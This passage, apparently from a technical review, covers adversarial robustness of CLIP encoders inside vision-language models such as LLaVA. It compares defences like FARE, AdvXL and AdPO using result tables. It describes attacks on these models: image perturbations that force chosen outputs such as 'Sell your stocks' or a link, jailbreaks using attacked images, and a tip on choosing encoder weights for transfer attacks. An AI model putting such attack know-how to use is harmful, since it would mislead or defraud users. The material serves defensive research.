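All these methods make an already trained CLIP robust using a single dataset. An alternative that takes more computation is to train on perturbed images from the start, using the same scheme with image-text pairs from the web and a contrastive loss like CLIP's own. CLIP's original training used 12.8 billion image views. At that scale, a one-step attack would roughly double the computation, and a ten-step attack would multiply it by about eleven.

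AdvXL is a family of encoders trained in this way, first with adversarial contrastive training on web-scale data and then with adversarial training on ImageNet. The AdvXLCLIP encoders, which led to fewer toxic outputs in the jailbreak test, went through only the first stage.

An AdvXL encoder never had to match CLIP's embedding, so its output can't be compared directly with CLIP's text embeddings. Malik and colleagues dealt with this by training a single matrix W that maps the output of the robust encoder $\phi_r$ onto that of CLIP's image encoder $\phi_c$:

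$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\,W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here B is the number of images in a batch. Both encoders stay fixed, and a single matrix can't add information that the robust encoder lacks. So if the mapped embeddings work for zero-shot classification, the robust encoder must already represent similar distinctions.

After the mapping, the two largest AdvXL encoders kept strong zero-shot accuracy on a range of datasets under ten steps of PGD at 1/255. Four encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did noticeably worse.

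Malik and colleagues credit the image-text training. However, the AdvXL encoders were also trained on far more images than the other four, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the texts from the effect of more data. The attack was also mild compared with those in the tests above.

### Choosing a training budget

A developer who fine-tunes CLIP has to choose how large the perturbations in training can be. Raising FARE's limit from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered its clean accuracy on the 13 datasets by 5.9 points, but raised its accuracy by 2.8 points under attacks at 2/255 and by 11.9 points under attacks at 4/255. The same change lowered TeCoA's accuracy under attacks at 2/255 from 43.6% to 42.3%, presumably because TeCoA lost so much accuracy overall.

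Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker perturbs a share p of all images at 4/255, the expected accuracy of the two FARE encoders is

$$67.0-46.5\,p\quad\text{(trained at 2/255)}\qquad 61.1-28.7\,p\quad\text{(trained at 4/255)}$$

The encoder with the larger training budget does better only if more than a third of the images are attacked. By the same calculation, FARE trained at 2/255 makes fewer errors overall than ordinary CLIP only if attacks at that budget affect more than about one image in eight.

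Average accuracy counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. Labelling a giraffe as a horse in a photo album does little harm, while a single error chosen by an attacker may be enough to defraud a user. A developer may accept lower average accuracy to prevent that kind of error.

Clean accuracy fell much more for a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32. In Dong and colleagues' tests, ordinary CLIP averaged 64.9% on clean images, while their own method scored 62.1% after training at 1/255, 52.3% at 2/255, 44.3% at 3/255 and 38.8% at 4/255. TeCoA and FARE scored nearly the same at 4/255, with 37.7% and 38.0%, so on this evidence the choice of loss hardly affects clean accuracy once the training budget is large.

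The other two studies contradict this. In both, FARE kept a lead of about seven points over TeCoA on clean images when the models were trained at 4/255. Dong and colleagues trained with only three PGD steps, while the others used ten, but nobody has tested whether that explains the difference.

### Pictures that are difficult without an attack

Clean accuracy on standard datasets may understate what an encoder loses when it is made robust. In an audit of 22 models by Jia and colleagues, robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on objects with misleading labels. The audit also included two other kinds of difficult picture, and none of the pictures had a small perturbation added.

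ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 ordinary photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong, although people recognise about 90% of them. The robust CLIP models averaged 34.2% accuracy on this set, below ordinary CLIP. The other set contains generated images of animals in odd situations, made from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A search procedure selected the prompt words whose images most often misled a classifier. Ordinary CLIP's accuracy on these images was 38.3%.

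The robust group, four FARE and two TeCoA encoders, did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of the tests of natural variation, which also covered segmentation and question answering. The two groups were comparable on ImageNet, but FARE and TeCoA train on that dataset, so a developer who checks a robust encoder only there would miss most of the loss.

Jia and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning can make natural weaknesses worse. The toy score suggests this may happen because training against small perturbations makes an encoder ignore faint clues, which may matter most when an object is partly hidden, unusually coloured or in a strange setting. The large losses on car models, which differ only in small details, fit this explanation, but the audit did not test it.

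The comparison between the groups is also rough, because it combines encoders trained with different methods. A stricter test would compare each robust encoder with the exact CLIP model it came from. For segmentation and question answering, the researchers attached extra components to frozen encoders, so those scores may not carry over to a complete system such as LLaVA.

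## Does an encoder's robustness survive inside a larger model?

A FARE encoder can replace the ordinary CLIP encoder in a trained LLaVA or OpenFlamingo model, and the rest of the model needs no retraining. Under attacks of size 4/255, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP scores almost zero, while LLaVA with a FARE encoder keeps about 40% of its clean performance. Encoders adversarially trained on web data keep more. How much robustness survives depends on the encoder and on how the later layers respond to the changes an attack still causes in its output.

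### When the output cannot change

Let z be the embedding of a clean image and m(z) the margin, meaning the score of the correct output minus the score of the best wrong one. Let S be the sensitivity of the later layers, the most that the margin can change when the embedding moves by one unit. If an attack moves the embedding by Δz, then

$$m(z+\Delta z)\ \ge\ m(z)-S\,\|\Delta z\|$$

and the correct output still wins whenever

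$$S\,\|\Delta z\|<m(z)$$

In a made-up example, suppose the margin is 1.0 and the sensitivity is 0.5. If an attack moves an ordinary encoder's embedding by 10, the margin could fall by 5.0, so the output is not guaranteed to stay the same, though the attack may still fail if the movement is in a harmless direction. If a robust encoder limits the movement to 1.5, the margin can fall by at most 0.75, so the attack cannot change the output. But if a developer puts the same robust encoder into a model with a margin of 1.0 and a sensitivity of 2, the margin could fall by 3.0, and the guarantee no longer holds even though the encoder is unchanged.

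A CLIP classifier's sensitivity is easy to bound because the only step after the encoder is a comparison of cosine similarities. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that no similarity changes by more than 2/‖z‖ times the embedding's movement, so the margin between two labels changes by at most 4/‖z‖ times that movement. Nobody has a useful bound of this kind for LLaVA. Multiplying the largest possible effect of each layer, over dozens of layers, gives a number far too large to guarantee anything.

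The other two quantities are also uncertain. PGD gives only a lower bound on the movement, and FARE's figure (about 9 at 4/255, compared with about 30 for ordinary CLIP) measures the movement of the summary vector, not of the patch tokens that LLaVA reads. The margin differs for every image, question and word. A caption is certain to stay the same only if the condition holds for every word, including the one with the smallest margin. For these reasons, the robustness of these encoders has been tested but not guaranteed.

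The condition also shows that retraining the later layers removes the need for the new encoder to stay close to the original CLIP. If the new encoder is plugged in without retraining, the later layers are still tuned to the original encoder's output. The relevant movement is then from the original encoder's clean embedding to the new encoder's attacked one, which is the distance that FARE's loss penalises. If the developer retrains the projector and the language model around the new encoder, the movement is measured from the new encoder's own clean embedding.

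### FARE in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the plug-in replacement on LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B. They left the projection layers and language models unchanged and ran their staged attack through each complete model. Each score below averages CIDEr on COCO and Flickr30k with accuracy on TextVQA and VQAv2, so the scores are useful only for comparing rows.

| Model and encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
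|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA, FARE trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA, FARE trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, ordinary CLIP | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA trained at 4/255 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE trained at 2/255 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
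| OpenFlamingo, FARE trained at 4/255 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

The encoder's robustness carries over only in part, and the larger model is still unreliable under attack. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA's COCO score fell from 102.4 on clean images to 40.9 under attack at 4/255, and its VQAv2 accuracy fell from 68.3% to 30.5%.

The same encoder protected LLaVA better than OpenFlamingo on COCO and TextVQA. At 4/255, LLaVA kept 40% of its clean COCO score and 39% of its clean TextVQA accuracy, while OpenFlamingo kept 31% and 16%. On VQAv2, both kept about 45%. The gap on COCO and TextVQA would be explained if OpenFlamingo's later layers were more sensitive, but OpenFlamingo was also the weaker model before the attack, and its margins may have been smaller.

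FARE's lead over TeCoA comes mostly from its higher clean scores, which one would expect from a loss that keeps the embedding near the original. With encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA kept 40% of its clean COCO score under attack with either method. Across the four tests, it kept 43% with TeCoA and 40% with FARE.

How much accuracy a model loses on clean images depends on the task. With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA lost about a quarter of its TextVQA accuracy (from 37.1% to 27.6%) but 8% of its VQAv2 accuracy. Reading small text depends on fine detail, and adversarial training makes an encoder rely less on faint detail. On POPE, the F1 score fell from 84.5 to 76.3. Accuracy on ScienceQA's picture questions fell only from 64.5% to 62.3%, but Cui and colleagues had found that such questions can often be answered from their text alone.

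### Forcing a chosen sentence

Robust encoders do far better against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen texts, among them "Sell your stocks" and a link to a website, on 25 images each, using 10,000 iterations of APGD. At 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with ordinary CLIP and none succeeded with the TeCoA and FARE encoders. At 4/255, 3.3% of attempts succeeded against the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 and 2.0% against its FARE counterpart, while none succeeded against the encoders trained at 4/255.

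The margin explains how a model can lose more than half of its caption score and still never produce the attacker's sentence. In a photograph of two horses in the snow, "dog" may score only slightly below "horse", so moving the embedding a little is enough to make the caption wrong. An instruction to sell stocks scores far lower, so the attacker has to move the embedding much further to produce it.

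If the 150 attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 2% could plausibly have produced zero successes. The result also depends on the perturbation budget. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test at 8/255 with three target texts, targeted attacks largely succeeded against FARE.

The same encoders also made LLaVA harder to jailbreak. Schlarmann and colleagues combined attacked images with 40 harmful requests. At an attack strength of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 requests when using ordinary CLIP and 15 when using FARE, compared with 12 and 13 with unattacked images. At 64/255, the counts were 36 and 23. The unattacked counts support the suspicion that some of the harmful output in the later jailbreak tests was unrelated to the attack. The researchers call their test preliminary because a better attack might succeed more often.

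### An attacker with the wrong encoder

An attacker who doesn't know the encoder has been replaced will compute the perturbation on ordinary CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked COCO images at 4/255 using LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, and that model scored 3.1 on them. LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 105.3 on the same images. With perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo, ordinary LLaVA scored 25.5 and the FARE version scored 108.8. Both FARE scores are close to its clean score on the full dataset, so these attacks had almost no effect on it.

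Malik and colleagues found that perturbations transferred much better from a LLaVA model with a FARE encoder to one with ordinary CLIP than in the opposite direction. At 8/255, perturbations computed through the FARE model lowered the ordinary model's COCO score from about 126 to about 45, while those computed on ordinary CLIP lowered the FARE model's score only from about 118 to 114. An attacker who is unsure which of the two encoders a victim uses would therefore do better to compute the perturbation on FARE, whose weights are public. Neither kind of perturbation had much effect on models with AdvXL encoders.

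### A stronger attack and better encoders

In 2026, Malik and colleagues compared eight encoders inside LLaVA-1.5 at an attack budget of 8/255, twice the budget used to train FARE. They retrained the FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders for images of 336 × 336 pixels to match LLaVA's usual format. The table gives average CIDEr on COCO and Flickr30k and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets, with 500 images per dataset. "APGD" means a single run against one human caption or answer, and the last two columns give results under the staged attack, APGD-Ensemble.

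| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, APGD | Captions, staged | Answers, staged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.34 | 5.06 | 1.09 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.56 | 38.98 | 13.03 | 14.19 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 30.26 | 11.18 | 13.12 |
| ViT-B/16, trained only on ImageNet | 54.33 | 20.32 | 7.26 | 10.12 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.89 | 54.72 | 32.93 | 21.28 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.71 | 56.25 | 34.39 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 64.10 | 41.57 | 25.92 |

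FARE keeps 45% of its clean caption score under the single run of APGD but only 15% under the staged attack. AdvXLCLIP-L falls less, from 67% to 43%. Testing only with the weaker attack would therefore greatly understate AdvXLCLIP-L's relative advantage, since it scores 1.6 times as high as FARE under APGD and 3.2 times as high under the staged attack.

A weak attack tends to shrink the measured gap between fragile and robust encoders, because the images it fails to spoil count as successes for both.

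AdvXLCLIP-L also loses little on clean images. It scores 96.1 on captions, against 100.3 for ordinary CLIP, and 51.9% on answers, against 54.6%. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H, the eighth encoder, scored 122.7 on clean COCO images, slightly above ordinary CLIP's 121.3. Under the staged attack, it scored 57.2. On POPE, AdvXLCLIP-L's F1 score was three points below ordinary CLIP's, while FARE's was about nine points below. Robustness therefore doesn't require the heavy loss of clean performance seen with TeCoA and FARE, which comes from short fine-tuning on ImageNet.

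In OpenFlamingo, AdvXLCLIP-L also had a higher average of clean and attacked performance than both FARE and ordinary CLIP on every task, so its advantage is not specific to LLaVA's design.

### Were the older encoders only plugged in?

An AdvXL encoder is not trained to match CLIP's embeddings, so it cannot work in LLaVA without a newly trained projector. Malik and colleagues put these encoders through LLaVA's standard two-stage training. If they plugged in FARE and Sim-CLIP without that training, any benefit from it would look like an advantage of the AdvXL encoders.

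The paper is unclear on this point. Its abstract calls the older methods "plug-and-play baselines", while its account of the results describes all the encoders as going through standard LLaVA training. The appendix helps to settle how much it matters. There the researchers trained FARE and AdvXL in the same way, updating all the weights of the language model. (In the main comparison they had updated only small added matrices, a cheaper method called LoRA.) These are the COCO scores under a single run of APGD:

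| Encoder and training of LLaVA | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, main comparison | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 |
| FARE, full training around the encoder | 117.9 | 61.1 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL-G, main comparison | 108.4 | 95.5 | 72.2 |
| AdvXL-G, full training around the encoder | 110.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 |

Full training improved FARE's clean score by nine points, more than any other encoder's, as would be expected if FARE had only been plugged in before. But ordinary CLIP also gained five points, so this is weak evidence that the main comparison was unfair to FARE. Under attack, FARE gained nothing, and AdvXL-G stayed far ahead. Results were similar under the staged attack. At 8/255, FARE scored 19.1 on COCO after full training, up from 17.9 in the main comparison, and AdvXL-G scored 46.6, up from 45.3. An unfair baseline therefore can't explain most of the gap between them.

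Retraining LLaVA on ordinary images seems to recover the clean performance that a plug-in replacement loses, but not robustness. The later layers adapt to the new embeddings, but nothing in that training makes them less sensitive when those embeddings move. Whether training LLaVA on attacked images does so is a separate question.

### Image-text pairs or scale?

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training on images with texts is the decisive factor, and that scale with images alone is not enough. Their main evidence is the poor result of the ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet. But that encoder is also smaller than AdvXLCLIP-L and was trained on far fewer images, as well as without texts.

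| Encoder | Size | Adversarial training | Texts in that training? | Captions, staged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | base | ImageNet | no | 7.3 |
| FARE | large | ImageNet, after ordinary CLIP training | no | 13.0 |
| AdvXL-H | huge | web data, then ImageNet | in the first stage | 32.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | large | web data | yes | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | huge | web data | yes | 44.2 |

The table cannot separate the effect of scale from the effect of texts, because every encoder with web-scale adversarial training also trained with texts, while those adversarially trained without texts used only ImageNet. Separating the two effects would require an encoder adversarially trained on web images without their texts, which the study did not include. The claim about "scale alone" is therefore untested, since the encoder used to represent it was not trained at scale.

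Some narrower conclusions do hold. FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L are the same size, so size can't explain the gap between them. FARE also started from an ordinary CLIP that had learnt from 400 million images with texts, so exposure to text is not enough by itself. FARE lacked large-scale adversarial training, as its two epochs on ImageNet covered only about 2.6 million perturbed images. Its loss also kept its embeddings close to those of the original CLIP, which Malik and colleagues consider the main limit on such methods. They may be right, but the only encoders in the study that trained briefly on ImageNet from the same starting point without this constraint used methods that performed worse.

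AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H give the clearest comparison, because AdvXLCLIP encoders stop before the ImageNet stage. Adding that stage lowered the caption score under the staged attack from 44.2 to 32.9 and the clean score from 100.0 to 82.9. Clean TextVQA accuracy fell by about half, from 42.3% to 21.0%. Training on class labels apparently makes an encoder discard information, such as writing, that does not help tell the classes apart. TeCoA's losses on unfamiliar datasets have a similar explanation. The AdvXL comparison supports training with texts more directly than the comparison with ViT-B/16 does, although it concerns a stage after pretraining.

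### Predicting which encoder will work

Training LLaVA around each candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues propose a lighter test to run first. They fit a single matrix that maps a robust encoder's output onto CLIP's, which took six epochs, and then measure how well the mapped embeddings do at zero-shot classification under a mild attack. The better they do, the better the encoder should work in LLaVA. The paper's main text gives the loss for fitting the matrix as one minus the cosine similarity, but the algorithm in the appendix minimises the squared distance.

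This might work because LLaVA's projector does a similar job, turning the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can use. If a single matrix can recover CLIP's distinctions between objects, a two-layer projector should be able to as well. The encoder may have discarded any distinctions that can't be recovered.

There is little evidence that the test predicts how well an encoder will do in LLaVA. Only three of the six robust encoders in the test were then tried in LLaVA. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well in both, and ViT-B/16 did badly in both. A random guess at which of the three was weak would be right a third of the time. The published test did not include FARE or the AdvXLCLIP encoders, so it did not predict the differences that matter most to a developer choosing among the better encoders.

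The test also uses classification and a budget of 1/255, while the LLaVA results come from much stronger attacks on captions and answers, at 8/255. An encoder could therefore pass the test and still fail under the attacks used in LLaVA.

A stronger and feasible check would be to put another encoder that did poorly in the test into LLaVA. This encoder is a ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. Its poor result already suggests that a larger network does not make up for the smaller dataset. Running it inside LLaVA would show whether the test result was a reliable guide, and would also partly separate the effects of size and data in the main comparison.

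### Two encoders, one of them robust

Some vision-language models combine the outputs of two image encoders to see more detail. It is natural to hope that a robust encoder could protect such a model while ordinary CLIP supplies the clean performance. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with several pairs and attacked each complete model with APGD. These are the COCO scores:

| Encoders | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
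|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 126.5 | 20.6 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 69.6 | 61.1 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 102.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP | 125.9 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 49.3 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 102.2 | 94.4 | 77.1 |

A model that uses both AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP performs almost like one that uses ordinary CLIP alone, with or without an attack. Adding CLIP to a model with AdvXL-G raised the clean score by 15 points and lowered the score under a 4/255 attack by 75 points. Replacing AdvXL-G with AdvXL-H gave much the same results.

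With two encoders, the condition for a safe output has two terms:

$$S_1\|\Delta z_1\|+S_2\|\Delta z_2\|<m$$

Suppose again that the margin is 1.0. The robust encoder's embedding moves by 1.5 and the ordinary one's by 10, and the later layers have a sensitivity of 0.25 to each. The robust encoder then contributes at most 0.375, but the ordinary one can contribute 2.5. The output would be safe only if the sensitivity to the ordinary encoder were below 0.0625. Training on clean images tends to raise that sensitivity, because ordinary CLIP gives better information on those images and the language model learns to rely on it.

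Malik and colleagues say that the least robust encoder inherently limits the whole model. The measurements support this for models trained only on clean images, but it goes too far as a general law. The pairs usually did slightly better than their weaker encoder alone, and a language model could in principle learn to disregard an encoder that contradicts the other, though the tested models had no chance to learn this from clean images. A pair of encoders also differs from a system that combines an agent with a separate checker, which can refuse an action when the agent and checker disagree.

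### Adding captions to FARE's loss

For a developer who can't retrain LLaVA, the alternative is a better plug-in encoder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, keep FARE's loss and add a second one that uses captions. They call the method DAFT. If t is the caption of image x and t⁻ is the most similar caption among the other images in the batch, the loss is

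$$\max\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t^-))-\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t))+a,\ 0\big)+\gamma\,\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

with a = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. Suppose that the attacked image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to the closest wrong one. The first term is then 0.25 − 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.15, and it disappears only when the correct caption leads by at least 0.2. The attacker in the inner loop raises both terms, so the perturbation pushes the image towards a particular plausible mistake.

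The researchers describe DAFT as the first method to use descriptive captions in this way, but QT-AFT had combined FARE's loss with descriptions a year earlier. They cite QT-AFT's paper but don't compare the two methods. They trained every method on COCO at 4/255 and tested each one in LLaVA-1.5 with a staged attack, on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Test and encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
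|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (CIDEr), FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 18.8 |
| Captions (CIDEr), DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 20.6 |
| Answers (%), FARE | 48.1 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 15.2 |
| Answers (%), DAFT | 47.5 | 30.1 | 24.5 | 16.6 |

Under attack, DAFT gains about two CIDEr points and one percentage point of answer accuracy, and it loses about as much on clean images. It came out ahead in 16 of the 18 comparisons over six datasets and three budgets. But all 18 compare the same two encoders, and retraining either one could change the results. The choice of test images alone adds an uncertainty of roughly 0.7 points to the average answer accuracy, nearly as much as the gain at 4/255.

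The gains were similar in OpenFlamingo, where DAFT raised the caption average at 4/255 from 23.8 to 25.5. When Wang and colleagues computed perturbations through OpenFlamingo and tested them on LLaVA, the two encoders scored almost the same, with caption averages of 65.4 for DAFT and 64.8 for FARE. Both scores are about twice those under a direct attack on LLaVA.

The researchers also tested the loss with parts removed. At 2/255, FARE's term alone gave a caption average of 39.2, the caption term alone gave 30.1, and both together gave 41.5. Replacing the captions with class names lowered the average to 26.3, well below the result for FARE's term alone. The class names therefore made the model less robust, which fits the objection that Schlarmann and colleagues raised against TeCoA.

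In one of these tests, comparing each image with the least similar wrong caption, instead of the most similar one, left almost no robustness, with a caption average of 6.7. Wang and colleagues reason that this comparison is so easy that the caption term quickly falls to zero and the encoder stops learning. But FARE's term should then still have produced a score near 39, so either that run left out FARE's term or something else went wrong.

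Changing the fine-tuning loss has so far improved robustness much less than changing the amount of adversarial training. At 8/255 under a staged attack, DAFT's caption average was 1.1 times FARE's, while AdvXLCLIP-L's was 3.2 times FARE's in the other study. The ratios are only roughly comparable because the two studies trained FARE on different images, but the contrast is large. Malik and colleagues also found that AdPO, a 2025 method that trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs over wrong ones, did better than FARE but remained similarly weak under the staged attack.

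### A robust text encoder

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion pass the user's prompt through CLIP's text encoder, so altering a few characters can change the embedding and therefore the picture. LEAF, a method from *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), fine-tunes the text encoder so that small edits move the embedding less, much as FARE does for images.

The hardened text encoder improved the pictures that image generators produced from attacked prompts. It also helped retrieval systems find more of the right matches when an attacker had altered the text. Combined with a robust image encoder, it protects both inputs of a retrieval system. Retrieval then only ranks results by cosine similarity, so the score changes less when the embedding moves less. In an image generator, the sensitivity of the later layers is as hard to bound as in LLaVA.

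LEAF does nothing for LLaVA or OpenFlamingo themselves, because both discard CLIP's text encoder and give the prompt straight to the language model.

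## Does it help to train the whole model against attacks?

Training LLaVA on attacked images might make its later layers less sensitive to an attack, because they learn to give the right answer from embeddings that the attack has moved. So far, this has brought a modest gain when the encoder was already robust. With a frozen, ordinary CLIP encoder, it gave no protection and cut the caption score on clean images by nearly half.

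### What to train

FARE and TeCoA train the encoder without a language model. This takes little compute, but their losses don't account for which changes to the embedding would change a caption. AdPO attaches a small language model during training and uses its output to correct the encoder. A developer can also leave the encoder unchanged and train the projector and the language model on attacked images. This is called adversarial instruction tuning, after the stage of LLaVA's training that uses instructions and answers.

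Malik and colleagues write its objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\sum_{l}\log p_\theta\big(y_l\mid y_{<l},\,x+\delta,\,q\big)\right]$$

where q is the prompt, y is the correct answer and θ stands for the weights in training. Suppose an example shows a horse, with the question "What animal is this?" The attack changes the image to make the answer "horse" less probable, and the update then changes the weights to make it more probable on that attacked image. The researchers used three steps of PGD at 4/255, so an update costs about four times as much as an ordinary one.

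### AdPO

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, adapt preference optimisation, a way of training language models on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Training makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model. In AdPO the model writes both answers itself. Its description y⁺ of the clean image x counts as better, and its description y⁻ of the attacked image x′ counts as worse:

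$$L_1=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x')}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x')}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's probability, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the normal description becomes twice as probable and the misled description becomes half as probable, the loss falls to 0.626.

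This loss discourages the misled description of the attacked image but doesn't reward the right one. A second loss, added to the first, does that:

$$L_2=-\sum_t \bar{p}_t\log p_t,\qquad p_t=p\big(y^+_t\mid y^+_{<t},\,x'\big)$$

The weight $\bar{p}_t$ equals $p_t$, but training treats it as a constant. A word with a probability of 0.6 gets twelve times the weight of one with 0.05, so training doesn't push the model hard towards improbable words.

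Liu and colleagues trained the encoder with a language model of 450 million parameters, but updated only the encoder's weights. Training ran for two epochs on ImageNet images without their labels. As in FARE, the attacks during training pushed the embedding away from its clean value. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Liu and colleagues then put the encoder into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

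| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean (%) | VQAv2, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| AdPO, trained at 2/255 | 115.3 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 37.6 |

AdPO keeps nearly all of the clean performance. None of the seven earlier methods in the comparison scored above 32.6 on COCO at 4/255. AdPO also worked on Qwen2.5-VL, which has an encoder of its own design. Clean TextVQA accuracy on that model stayed at 79.2%, compared with 65.1% for FARE.

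The size of AdPO's lead over FARE is less certain. FARE's averages in this test match those Schlarmann and colleagues published, so Liu and colleagues probably copied the figures and attacked only some of the encoders themselves. They describe the attack's runs against several human captions but not its final stage at single precision. If they skipped that stage, their attack on AdPO was weaker than the one used on FARE.

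In AdPO's own test at 8/255, AdPO scored 42.5 on COCO and FARE scored 25.2. But Malik and colleagues later found the two similarly weak under APGD-Ensemble. The disagreement may come partly from the baseline, because Malik and colleagues trained FARE at 4/255, while the AdPO study trained it at 2/255.

Liu and colleagues also found that their encoder can fail when the attacker's target sentence is close to the correct caption. An attacker could change "walking down a busy street" to "playing on a busy street", or a frisbee to a plate. Such targets score only slightly below the correct caption. None of 100 targeted attacks at 4/255 succeeded with sentences unrelated to the picture.

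### Training the projector and the language model

Malik and colleagues tried adversarial instruction tuning with ordinary CLIP and with AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder adversarially trained on web images and texts. They kept both encoders frozen. The scores are averages over two caption datasets and four question-answering datasets.

| Encoder and images in instruction tuning | Captions, clean | Captions, APGD at 4/255 | Captions, staged at 8/255 | Answers, clean (%) | Answers, staged at 8/255 (%) |
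|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, clean images | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary CLIP, attacked images | 54.8 | 3.3 | below 1 | 36.6 | below 1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, clean images | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, attacked images | 92.1 | 81.2 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

With ordinary CLIP, the training reduced the clean caption score by 45%. It also lowered the score under a single run of APGD, from 9.6 to 3.3. The staged attack can't show a similar drop because the model scored almost nothing under it both before and after the training.

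With the robust encoder, the training raised accuracy on attacked questions by 4.3 percentage points, about three times the uncertainty from the choice of test images. The gain of 1.9 on captions is less certain. The researchers report one run per setting, and runs with one or five attack steps instead of three scored 42.1 and 42.7. Under the single run of APGD at 4/255, the training did not improve results on either task.

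Training may also lower clean caption scores more than the study states. The study reports a clean average of 92.1 after training, but its separate scores of 112.8 on COCO and 64.8 on Flickr30k average 88.8. On POPE, however, training raised the clean F1 score from 83.4 to 84.8.

### Should the encoder change too?

Malik and colleagues varied which of LLaVA's two training stages (the projector alone, then the projector and language model together) used attacked images, and whether the encoder's weights also changed in the second. These are the caption averages under the staged attack at 8/255, all with AdvXLCLIP-L:

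| Stages with attacked images | Encoder frozen | Encoder updated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | – |
| Second only | 43.5 | 35.1 |
| Both | 42.0 | 36.8 |

Using attacked images in the first stage as well made little difference. Updating the encoder left the model less robust than if it had never trained on attacked images. Malik and colleagues conclude that training must preserve the encoder's robust features. This is plausible, since the encoder had learnt them from web-scale data, while instruction tuning is short and uses a weak attack. The loss of robustness was much smaller under milder attacks. With a single run of APGD at 4/255, updating the encoder lowered the caption average only from 81.2 to 79.4.

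### Why does it fail with ordinary CLIP?

According to Malik and colleagues, training the whole model against attacks is unstable because CLIP's features are fragile, and it damages the link between images and language. They call a robust encoder a strict prerequisite.

An example with invented distances shows how a frozen encoder could cause the failure. Suppose the embeddings of a horse picture and a dog picture lie 12 units apart, and an attack can move either of them by 10 in any direction. The attacker can move both to the midpoint. The later layers then have to treat the two pictures alike, so at least one answer will be wrong. Training on such examples teaches the language model to rely less on the image, which also harms its captions of clean pictures. If a robust encoder limits the movement to 1.5, the embeddings stay at least 9 units apart, and the later layers can learn to distinguish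 them.

Measurements of the projector's output fit this account. The cosine similarity between the features of an attacked image and those of the clean one was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 in the adversarially trained model with AdvXLCLIP-L.

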